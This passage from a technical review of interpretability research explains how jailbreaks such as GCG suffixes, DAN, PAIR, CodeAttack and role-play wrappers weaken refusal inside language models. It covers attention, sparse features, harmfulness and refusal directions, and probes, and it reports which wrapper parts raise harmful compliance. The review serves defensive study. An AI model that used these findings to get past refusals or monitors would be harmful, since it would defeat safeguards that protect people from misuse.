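To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at a template token comes from each part of the prompt. Let $Y_{T\to i}$ be the sum of everything that the heads of one layer copy to token $i$ from a stretch of text $T$, such as the request or the suffix. The full attention output $Y_i$ is the sum of these parts, and the dominance score of $T$ is

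$$D_{T\to i}=\frac{\langle Y_{T\to i},\,Y_i\rangle}{\lVert Y_i\rVert^2}$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Suppose the request contributes (0, 2), the suffix (3, 1) and the template itself (1, 0). The full output is (4, 3), with a squared length of 25.

| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Dot product with (4, 3) | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (0, 2) | 6 | 0.24 |
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 15 | 0.60 |
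| Template | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.16 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 25 | 1.00 |

The scores sum to one because the contributions sum to $Y_i$. If a contribution points against $Y_i$, its score is negative, and the other scores sum to more than one.

Dominance depends on the vector the head copies from a token as well as on the attention weight, so a token that receives half the weight can still contribute almost nothing if its vector is very short. Dominance does not depend on the refusal direction. A suffix with a dominance score of 0.60 could be pushing the state towards refusal, away from it or at right angles to it, and only projecting the suffix's contribution onto the refusal direction can distinguish these cases.

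Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with six other types of suffix and found that the GCG suffixes' dominance was about 1.5 times as high. So the other suffixes also contribute a good deal to the template tokens. Among the GCG suffixes, those that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance.

A suffix's influence inside the model could be a side effect of whatever makes the suffix effective, so Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened that influence. Attack success fell by at least half, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. This makes it much more likely that the influence helps cause attacks to succeed. Some attacks may still succeed after the intervention, either because it is incomplete or because they work in another way.

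### What happens in individual heads

Arditi and colleagues measured each attention head's direct contribution to refusal by projecting its output at the last token onto the refusal direction, then studied the eight heads with the largest contributions on harmful requests. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, these heads normally attend mostly to the request. When an adversarial suffix was added, their attention moved to the suffix and their contributions to refusal fell sharply. Random suffixes of the same length had much less effect, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the change.

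Arditi and colleagues did not test whether restoring the heads' attention to the request brings back refusal. Their analysis of suffixes, which they call preliminary, does not establish how much of the fall comes from reduced attention to the request and how much from the suffix's content.

Yin and colleagues add evidence for the latter. They worked backwards from a middle-layer refusal direction through the $W_{OV}$ matrices of earlier heads, which also credits heads that affect refusal only through later ones. A projection of each head's direct output would miss these. They then compared each head's scores on harmful requests that Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B refused with its scores on attacked versions that succeeded, using the overlap between the two distributions:

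$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int \min\big(p_1(x),\,p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

The overlap ranges from 0, when the distributions have no values in common, to 1, when they are identical. If a head scores high on 70% of plain requests but on only 20% of attacked ones, and low on the rest, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Yin and colleagues looked for heads with an overlap below 0.5 whose scores fell under attack, and found them mostly in early layers. Suppressing eight of these heads on requests the model normally refused raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95%.

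They also split the heads' scores by token and found that the fall came from negative contributions by the tokens the attack had added. In the toy head, this corresponds to a suffix whose content measures −2 rather than 0, so loss of attention to the request cannot fully explain the fall.

However, this analysis covered only successful attacks, which were rare. Of about 10,000 attack samples, 378 pairs qualified for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. Without failed attacks for comparison, it is hard to know whether the same heads also lose activity when an attack fails. Yin and colleagues describe suppressing these heads as a sufficient pathway, but not necessarily the only one that real attacks use. Other heads, in the middle layers, stayed active even when attacks succeeded.

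### Lost attention and attention sinks

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the loss of attention by itself. For each head, they added up the weight that the last input token gives to the harmful request, and divided the total with the attack, $p_a$, by the total without it, $p_b$:

$$\mathrm{ar}=\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

In the toy head, this attention rate is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

They ran GCG on 100 harmful requests in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma2 9B, the median rate across all heads was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so its presence alone took away about a fifth of the attention at the typical head, and the search caused the rest of the fall. The other three models showed the same pattern.

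Hu and colleagues then tried to reverse the loss by sharpening attention, which means dividing all scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before converting them into weights. They tested this on several kinds of attacks that had all succeeded. The success rate fell from 100% to 28% in Gemma2 9B and 47% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 75% in Mistral 7B.

Sharpening shifts attention toward whatever already has the most weight, however, so it does not necessarily return attention to the request. With $T$ = 0.5, the toy weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 become about 0.38, 0.02 and 0.60, so the suffix gains weight and the request loses a little. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that the attack would then fail because the model loses track of the harmful request and answers something else. A lower success rate under sharpening is therefore not good evidence that restored attention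 brought back refusal.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) connects the attention that suffixes receive with attention sinks, which occur in transformers more generally. Attention sinks are tokens, such as punctuation and the marker at the start of the text, that receive disproportionate attention from later tokens. Tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks. Weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%. The sinks also changed the residual stream along the refusal direction, and small changes in successive layers added up to a large loss of the refusal component.

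These studies all find that effective suffixes have an unusually strong influence on the tokens after them and that this influence weakens refusal, but they differ on how. Arditi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues emphasise the attention that the request loses, while the results on sinks and on negative token contributions suggest that the content the suffix adds is important. Both probably matter, but knockout cannot separate them because it removes the suffix's attention weight and its content together. A better test would set the suffix's content to zero and keep the attention weights unchanged. The toy head would then write 2, compared with 1 under the full attack and 4 after knockout.

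It is also unclear why particular unreadable strings attract so much attention, or why a suffix with high dominance can still fail on some requests.

### Sparse features

Another approach is to describe what the hidden state contains before and after the suffix. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h=\sum_{k}a_k\mathbf{v}_k+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

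Each dictionary vector $\mathbf{v}_k$ represents a feature, $a_k$ is its activation strength, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part the network fails to reproduce. The dictionary has many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions, but training keeps almost all the activations at zero for any one state. For example, with the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third feature alone can represent the state (3, 3), at strength 3. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, but these labels can be wrong.

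Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction, estimated how much each affected the first word of a refusal, and kept the 20 with the largest effects overall. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and changing these was the most effective way to stop refusals. Yeo and colleagues call these refusal features, and they call the features specific to some categories, which tend to represent topics such as violence, harm features.

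The two groups are active in different places. Harm features tend to respond to particular words in the request, while refusal features peak on the template tokens. To test whether one group drives the other, Yeo and colleagues forced the harm features to negative values and measured the suppression rate of the refusal features,

$$\Delta A=\frac{A_{\mathrm{before}}-A_{\mathrm{after}}}{A_{\mathrm{before}}}$$

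The rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for much larger sets of random features. This fits the attention results well. The model picks up harmful content at the request's tokens, before the suffix, and attention carries it to the template tokens after the suffix, where the refusal features become active.

GCG suffixes did not work on either model, so Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes that frame the request as fiction or satire, for instance. They added each suffix one token at a time and measured the suppression rate after every token. If the refusal features have a total activation of 10 on the plain request, and 9, 4 and 3 after the first, second and third tokens of a suffix, the rates are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, and the second token accounts for most of the suppression. In an example from Gemma, the rate rose similarly, with a large jump at a single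 framing word.

After that word, suppressing the harm features had much less additional effect. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the word affects the refusal features in a similar way to suppressing the harm features. A simpler explanation is that once a suffix has removed most of the refusal features' activation, little is left for any other intervention to remove.

The full suffixes suppressed the refusal features by 72% in Gemma but only 35% in Llama. The words with the largest effects also made less intuitive sense in Llama. Both percentages compare the request with the suffix to the request alone, so they include any effect that harmless text of the same length would have. They are also not fully independent of the fall in projection, because Yeo and colleagues picked candidate features by their similarity to the refusal direction, although that similarity was modest (an average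 cosine of 0.23 for the refusal features). The features add detail about which words cause the fall and where in the prompt the model represents harm and refusal.

### Readable wrappers

The results for unreadable suffixes may not apply to wrappers, because a persona or story placed before the request can change the states at the request's tokens. Attention can then carry the altered states to the template. Knocking out the connection from the wrapper to the template would not block this route. A wrapper could therefore succeed even if the template tokens attended to the request as much as usual.

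There is some evidence that wrappers reduce attention to the request. Hu and colleagues tested AutoDAN, which produces readable framings, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a series of example conversations before the request. They replaced varying amounts of the added text, from none to all, with a meaningless placeholder. When they kept more of the original text, attacks succeeded more often and the attention rate fell. But readable text may attract more attention than a string of placeholders whether or not it is adversarial, so the experiment also needed harmless stories and conversations of similar length as controls. Yin and colleagues included both suffixes and readable attacks but pooled them when classifying attention heads, so it is difficult to tell whether the same heads lose activity under each.

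Yeo and colleagues also made a more direct comparison of the features' activation, using harmful requests reworded to look innocent. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be openly harmful, and kept the cases where the model refused the open version. The table shows how much less the features activated on the disguised version than on the open one.

| Model | Features | Disguise succeeded | Disguise failed |
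|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as much when the disguise worked as when it failed. Comparing successful and failed disguises gives better evidence than a comparison with plain requests alone, since failed disguises also change the wording. The result resembles that of a suffix attack, but the mechanism may differ. In Gemma, the harm features also fell considerably, perhaps because the rewording, unlike a suffix, removed the words that normally activate them.

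Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, suggest how a readable rewrite might silence a feature even when the request still tends to activate it. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what a feed-forward block does to its input. When one feature is active, its output can lower the input to another. The total suppression of a feature $f$ on a prompt $P$ is

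$$\gamma_f(P)=\sum_{s}\lvert w_{s\to f}\rvert\,\bar a_s(P)$$

where the sum runs over active features $s$ with a negative connection $w_{s\to f}$ to $f$, and $\bar a_s$ is their average activation across the prompt. Suppose a safety feature becomes active when its input exceeds 2, and the request provides 5. A fictional framing activates two other features at strengths 4 and 5, with connections of −0.5 and −0.4. The suppression is 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves an input of 1, and the safety feature stays silent.

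Swain and Dutta tested this in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. When the rewrites succeeded, suppression of the features that scored highest on Swain and Dutta's measure rose two- to fourfold, and the activation of these features fell by up to 80%. Swain and Dutta also strengthened the suppressing features without changing a refused prompt. The models then complied more often with requests related to the safety feature, but the same intervention on random features did not have this effect.

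Features that a framing activates can therefore weaken refusal by suppressing other features, so a wrapper may succeed for this reason rather than because the model attends less to the request. But the connections in the formula run directly from one feature to another through the residual stream and leave out attention, so they cannot show how the framing's content reached the tokens where the suppression takes place. To find out, researchers could block attention from the wrapper to the request and from the wrapper to the template separately, and see which restores refusal.

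## Whether the model still registers the harm

A successful attack might make a harmful request produce much the same hidden states as an innocent one. Or the model might still represent the request as harmful, with the attack disrupting only the step from that representation to refusal. A monitor that detects harmfulness from the hidden states would miss the first kind of attack but catch the second.

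Researchers have published evidence for both. Part of the conflict comes from reading different tokens, and part of it is real, because attacks differ.

### Suffixes leave the request's tokens alone

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extracted a direction for harmfulness from Vicuna 13B that classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy. Adding an adversarial suffix made the model comply with harmful instructions in the vast majority of cases, and telling it to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase did so about half the time. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90% under both attacks, so they concluded that a failure to detect the harm does not explain why the model complies.

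Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a suffix lowered the refusal component at the last token to about the level of harmless requests. Both findings can be true, partly because accuracy does not measure the size of a signal. Suppose harmful requests score between 5 and 7 along some direction and harmless ones between −1 and 1. If an attack lowers the harmful scores to between 2 and 3, a threshold of 1.5 still sorts every request correctly, although the signal has more than halved. High accuracy means the two groups are still distinguishable, but the difference between them may be too small to trigger a refusal.

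Whether the model still registers the harm also depends on which token's hidden state is measured. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the states at the request's tokens, and any information about harm in those states remains. It is still unclear how much of that information reaches the template tokens that follow the suffix.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) examines the hidden state at the final template token using a dictionary of labelled concept vectors. GCG suffixes moved the state towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure", which is evidence against the idea that the suffixes make a request look harmless. But one of the three largest shifts in Qwen 3 8B was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. Random gibberish might cause the same shift, so some of the movement may have little to do with the attack.

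A model can also represent harm without tending to refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless requests in 12 small models. The models included base models, which have not had chat training, and models with their refusal direction removed.

### The harmfulness direction

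If harm and refusal are separate signals, they may be easiest to read at different tokens. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template. Zhao, Huang and colleagues recorded the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group the hidden states resembled when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

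At the end of the instruction, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even for harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused the request. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, so the difference between the two positions exists without an attack.

The harmfulness direction is the difference in means at the end of the instruction:

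$$\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{harm}}=\bar h_{\mathrm{inst}}(\mathrm{harmful})-\bar h_{\mathrm{inst}}(\mathrm{harmless})$$

The harmfulness direction has the same form as the refusal direction, which comes from the template tokens. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates cannot show whether the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, so a harmful request should now produce an affirmative word. The table gives the model's typical answers.

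| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as a changed judgement would. Here it produces "Certainly", so it cannot simply be promoting words of refusal. This is good evidence that the direction carries information about harm.

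The test shows less about the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues argue that adding this direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because the model still answers "No" for harmless requests. But adding it also produces "No" for harmful requests, which suggests that it promotes that word whatever the question. The test might therefore have missed a change in judgement.

Zhao and colleagues then applied both readings to jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They scored each prompt by whether its state was closer to those of the refused harmful requests or the accepted harmless ones, and called this the model's "belief" about harmfulness or refusal. The refusal score was negative overall for jailbreaks. The harmfulness score remained high for some of them, so the researchers claim only that "certain" methods preserve the harm signal.

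A classifier based on the harmfulness reading flagged 75% of persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen 2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, flagged 17.8%. So most of these prompts still registered as harmful in Qwen 2, but some did not, even though they all used the same kind of attack.

Detecting a harm signal is also easier than using it to restore refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the reply. A monitor that used this signal caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the most successful attempts to add the harm direction during the reply restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of benign ones.

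### Personas, rewrites and code

The best early evidence for the first view comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, who measured the cosine similarity between the model's hidden state and their harmfulness vector at each token. For several jailbreaks, the similarity at the end of the instruction was substantially lower than for plain harmful questions. They suggest that these attacks reduce the model's perception of harm. However, their vector behaves much like a refusal direction, so the lower similarity might partly reflect a loss of refusal.

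In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions on the same prompts. They computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, reading harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at a template token. They then examined successful jailbreaks that used DAN, a persona prompt; PAIR, which rewrites the request; or CodeAttack, which disguises it as a programming task. The table shows the results at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B.

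| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no attack | Active | Active |
| Harmless | Inactive | Inactive |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Negative | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN fits the second view well, and CodeAttack fits the first. PAIR is hard to explain under either view because the harm signal is gone, as the first view predicts, but the refusal direction is active and the model still complies.

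The choice of layer may explain this. Chua and colleagues focused on the layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct, but the refusal direction may have little control over the reply at those layers. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaks around layer 12, where the overlap would make the three attacks hard to tell apart, and falls in later layers.

The results for PAIR also depend on the model and the measure. In Qwen 2.5 7B, PAIR prompts had moderate to high projections onto both directions at the layer Chua and colleagues plotted. But when they plotted the cosine between PAIR prompts and the harmfulness direction across all layers, it was negative in both models. The results for CodeAttack are more consistent, since its prompts overlapped with harmless ones in both models, and in Llama their cosine with the harmfulness direction stayed near zero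 at every layer.

Chua and colleagues also looked for harm in the reply itself. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 reply tokens and computed two further directions:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\mathrm{reply}}_{\mathrm{harm}}=\bar h_{\mathrm{harmful}}-\bar h_{\mathrm{benign}},\qquad \mathbf{v}^{\mathrm{reply}}_{\mathrm{refusal}}=\bar h_{\mathrm{refusal}}-\bar h_{\mathrm{harmful}}$$

The researchers then scaled each new direction to unit length. They obtained the harmful replies by removing the refusal direction so that the model would answer. Replies to the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks resembled ordinary harmful replies along both new directions. Replies to CodeAttack had lower activations along these directions but were still distinct from benign replies.

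Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it missed the harm in the prompt, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Once the model has written harmful text, that text is part of its input, so the hidden states may differ from benign ones simply because the text does. They also took each category's reading at the token where it peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. The two reply directions have a cosine of 0.69 at layer 27 in Qwen, compared with 0.27 in Llama, so in Qwen they are far from independent measurements.

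Training results give some indirect support for the difference between CodeAttack and the other attacks. HARC, the paper's training method, trains the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and harmful replies. In Llama, it cut PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6% but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. This would make sense if CodeAttack leaves little harm signal to strengthen. But ordinary refusal training on the same data cut PAIR's success rate to 5% and left CodeAttack's at about 46%, so the contrast between the two attacks does not depend on linking the directions. The drop in PAIR's success rate is also surprising if its prompts really contain no sign of harm.

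### Role-play with matched requests

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a benign counterpart for each of 920 harmful requests, matching its topic, grammatical form and output format. They ran both versions without a wrapper and inside four role-play wrappers, such as a historical case study.

In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the wrappers reduced the refusal rate for the harmful requests from between 41% and 99% to an average of at most 10% across wrappers.

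Chowdhury and colleagues measured the difference between harmful and benign states before and after wrapping. With bars for averages over tokens and requests, the plain and wrapped contrasts are

$$\mathbf r=\bar h^{\mathrm{plain}}_{\mathrm{harmful}}-\bar h^{\mathrm{plain}}_{\mathrm{benign}},\qquad \boldsymbol\delta=\bar h^{\mathrm{wrapped}}_{\mathrm{harmful}}-\bar h^{\mathrm{wrapped}}_{\mathrm{benign}}$$

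Both requests in a pair have the same wrapper, so anything it does equally to both cancels out. The score is the part of the wrapped contrast that lies along the plain one, as a fraction of the plain one's length:

$$\rho(\boldsymbol\delta\mid\mathbf r)=\frac{\langle\boldsymbol\delta,\mathbf r\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf r\rVert^2}$$

This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score harmfulness retention at the request's tokens and refusal transfer at the template tokens.

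If the plain contrast is (4, 0) and the wrapped contrast is (1, 2), their dot product is 4 and the squared length of the plain contrast is 16, so the score is 4/16 = 0.25. The wrapped contrast is 56% as long as the plain one, and the cosine between them is 0.45. The score is the product of these two numbers, so it can fall because the wrapped contrast is shorter or because it points in a different direction.

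The next table gives average scores over the final quarter of layers for requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. It includes only requests that the model refused without the wrapper, and separates those it still refused with the wrapper from those it no longer refused.

| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
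|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

The Qwen 3 results have gaps because the model refused none of the wrapped requests. On HarmBench, the second set of requests, retention was 0.79 to 0.88 when the wrapper worked. Transfer was 0.09 to 0.25 when the wrapper worked and 0.35 to 0.40 when it failed.

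Retention is high and about the same whether the wrapper works or fails, but transfer is much lower when it works. The harm signal at the template tokens therefore distinguishes success from failure much better here than the signal at the request.

However, even failed wrappers reduce transfer to about 0.3 on AdvBench, and it is unclear how much of this fall is due to role-play without a neutral wrapper of the same length for comparison. Some groups are also tiny. With one wrapper, only 4 of 457 requests to Llama were still refused. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a shared reference direction and without the smallest groups. The gap in transfer remained, ranging from 0.22 to 0.45.

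The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a one-line system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, which is another possible confound. Gemma does not accept system messages, so its plain and wrapped prompts do not differ in this way, and it shows the same pattern.

The template tokens may still contain information about harm even when transfer is low. When the wrappers worked on AdvBench requests, the contrast at the template tokens shrank to between 17% and 29% of its length without the wrappers, compared with 88% to 99% at the request. A classifier may still separate two groups of states when the gap between their averages is small. Measuring accuracy on the same wrapped prompts could therefore produce Zou, Phan and colleagues' result, while measuring the size of the refusal signal could produce Arditi and colleagues' result.

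### The eight combinations

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each wrapper into three parts: a persona before the request, a scenario that frames it, and closing instructions after it that specify the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations on 457 request pairs, using a language model as the judge. The figures below are averages for harmful requests across Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5.

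| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

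Each part of the prompt has little effect on its own. The scenario raises harmful compliance by 5 points by itself, but by 39 when added to the closing instructions. Combining the scenario with the persona also gives almost the same refusal rate as combining it with the closing instructions, but harmful compliance differs by 15 points.

Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raises harmful compliance from 19.3% to 65.8%. Because these instructions come after the request, the hidden states at the request's tokens are the same with or without them. The increase must therefore come from what happens at later tokens.

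This result does not depend much on the judge, although the judge was often unsure. When Chowdhury and colleagues included Qwen 3, the increase averaged 54 points. It would still be 18 points if every reply labelled "other" or marked as uncertain were given the least favourable label. The interaction between the three parts is less certain, because relabelling could reverse its sign.

### Edits that restore refusal

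If role-play works by weakening the harmful–benign contrast at the template tokens, putting the contrast back should restore refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding the missing part to the states there, at one layer at a time:

$$h'=h+\alpha(\mathbf r-\boldsymbol\delta)$$

In the toy case, $\mathbf r-\boldsymbol\delta$ is (3, −2), and a strength $\alpha$ of 1 restores exactly what the wrapper removed. With the best settings, the edit made Llama refuse every request it had stopped refusing, under all four wrappers. Refusal rates reached 76% to 100% in Gemma and 71% to 100% in Qwen 2.5, depending on the wrapper and the set of requests. Results for Qwen 3 varied widely between wrappers. On AdvBench, its refusal rate rose by at least 99 percentage points under two wrappers but by only 0.2 points under another.

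This result is weaker support for the second view than it might seem. The edits worked best at strengths between 1.5 and 3, so they added more than the wrapper had removed. Chowdhury and colleagues also chose the settings on the same requests they had used to compute the directions. The experiment shows that the template tokens can control refusal, but a strong enough edit towards refusal might work regardless of what the wrapper had done.

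A related edit, tested on separate requests, moved the states at the template tokens towards their average in prompts without one part of the wrapper. With no persona present, using this edit to undo the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. But it also raised refusal of the benign counterparts by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. These edits evidently restored a general tendency to refuse, largely regardless of whether the request was harmful.

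Patching was more selective. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it in Llama with one wrapper. They ran each request with the closing instructions but without the scenario, then copied the outputs of three attention heads at the template tokens into the run that included both. Compliance with 258 harmful requests fell by 56 percentage points, while refusal of their benign counterparts changed by at most 0.4 points. Because the copied outputs came from the same request, patching could restore a signal in a harmful request that its benign counterpart never had. This is the study's best evidence that role-play weakens a signal specific to harmful requests.

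The benign counterparts are an imperfect control, because the judge marked 31% of the replies to them in this wrapper as harmful even before the edit. Of the 258 requests, 230 had appeared in earlier analyses that might have influenced where the researchers looked. Copying in the opposite direction, from the run with the scenario to the run without it, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so the three heads account for only part of the scenario's effect. Chowdhury and colleagues also have not shown that the heads act through the contrast that refusal transfer measures.

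### Which attacks hide the harm

The second view fits attacks that leave the request's wording intact. For suffixes, this follows from the model's design. For role-play, the evidence is the high retention scores, the effect of the closing instructions and the patching result. DAN's pattern in Llama is also consistent with this view. The first view fits CodeAttack best, since the code doesn't preserve the original wording and neither direction responds much to the prompt. Persuasion and PAIR fall between the two views, perhaps because some rewrites preserve more of the request's meaning. In Gemma, Yeo and colleagues' harm features also fell considerably when a harmless-looking rewording succeeded.

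Whether a model appears to register the harm in a prompt can depend on which token researchers read. In Llama, DAN and CodeAttack look alike at the last template token because both suppress refusal, and they differ only in the harmfulness reading. "The end of the instruction" is also ambiguous in an adversarial prompt. When a wrapper continues after the request, the last token of the user's message is part of the wrapper, and its state can change even though the states at the request do not. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery could therefore find a lower harmfulness reading at the end of a prompt for which Chowdhury and colleagues would find high retention at the request.

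The model may still represent a CodeAttack prompt as harmful. Chua and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction from ordinary requests, and harm in code might lie along another direction. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an analysis of Olmo 3 7B, found that different categories of harm do not converge on a single direction even in ordinary text. A better test would be to disguise each harmful request and its benign counterpart in the same code, then check whether their hidden states still differ consistently.

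## Where attacked prompts fall between harmful and harmless ones

Plain harmful requests and harmless requests form separate clusters of hidden states, and researchers often describe a successful jailbreak as moving a request from the harmful cluster to the harmless one. Studies disagree about where attacked prompts end up, partly because they use different measurement tools. Some place attacked prompts among the harmless ones, and others place them among the harmful ones, between the clusters or outside both.

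### Plots, distances and probes

A scatter plot needs two numbers for each prompt, and the usual source is principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the unit vector along which the states vary most:

$$\mathbf{w}_1=\arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert=1}\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}h\big)$$

The second principal component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. PCA does not use the labels, so the components may not separate harmful from harmless requests.

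Suppose two harmful requests have the states (0, 1) and (10, 1), and two harmless ones have (0, −1) and (10, −1). The variance is 25 along the first axis, which might reflect length, and 1 along the second. The first principal component is therefore the first axis, which explains 25/26, or 96%, of the variance. But both groups have the same values on that axis, and only the second axis separates them, which it does perfectly. Overlap in a plot is thus weak evidence of overlap in the full space, which has thousands of dimensions, because groups or individual states that look close in a plot may be far apart in a dimension it leaves out.

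The axes also depend on which prompts went into the analysis. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) fits PCA separately for each model and condition, and states that axes cannot be compared across panels. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted seven families of attack in Llama 3.1 8B alongside four sets of benign prompts. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts. Dang and colleagues note that the plots alone cannot show whether a shared safety direction exists in the full space.

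The comparison also depends on which harmless prompts are used. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that the benign prompts in JailbreakBench, many of which touch on sensitive topics, are harder to tell from harmful prompts than everyday requests are. The paper measured trends in entropy, not the positions of hidden states, but clusters of hidden states are probably also harder to separate when the harmless prompts touch on sensitive topics.

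Probes classify each hidden state directly, without a plot. Three simple kinds are common, and all project the state onto one direction and compare the result with a threshold.

| Probe | Direction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fitted to the labels | Fitted to the labels |
| Cluster | Difference between the class means | Midpoint between the means |
| PCA | First principal component | Midpoint between the class medians |

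The cluster probe assigns a state to the nearer class mean, so it appears to measure distance. But with means $c_H$ for harmful and $c_S$ for harmless prompts, the difference between the squared distances is

$$\lVert h-c_H\rVert^2-\lVert h-c_S\rVert^2=2\,(c_S-c_H)^{\top}\Big(h-\frac{c_H+c_S}{2}\Big)$$

A cluster probe's classification depends only on a state's projection onto the difference in means, so at a template token the probe is a refusal direction with a threshold. In the toy example, the means are (5, 1) and (5, −1). The linear and cluster probes classify all four states correctly, while the PCA probe does no better than chance.

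None of these probes can label a prompt as neither harmful nor harmless. Every plain prompt lies within 5 of its own group's mean, but an attacked prompt at (40, −0.5) lies 35.00 from the harmless mean and 35.03 from the harmful one. The cluster probe labels it harmless, although its distances from the two means would show that it belongs to neither group.

A linear probe usually has enough adjustable weights to fit a few hundred training prompts perfectly, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative. That accuracy depends on the test. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained linear probes on a dataset that included attacked prompts, and their accuracy rose from 76% in early layers to 93% in later ones. High accuracy shows that the states contain the information, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

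### Anchor prompts and the acceptance direction

In an early study of where attacked prompts fall, *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) fitted PCA to 100 harmful and 100 harmless "anchor" prompts with similar wording. One harmless anchor asks how to capture moments with a camera on a family trip, and its harmful counterpart asks how to capture a person. The similar wording makes harmfulness the main difference between the groups. In Llama-2 7B, the first two components explained 50.4% of the variance, and 85.6% of that was variation between the two groups. In Gemma 7B, the groups were much harder to separate.

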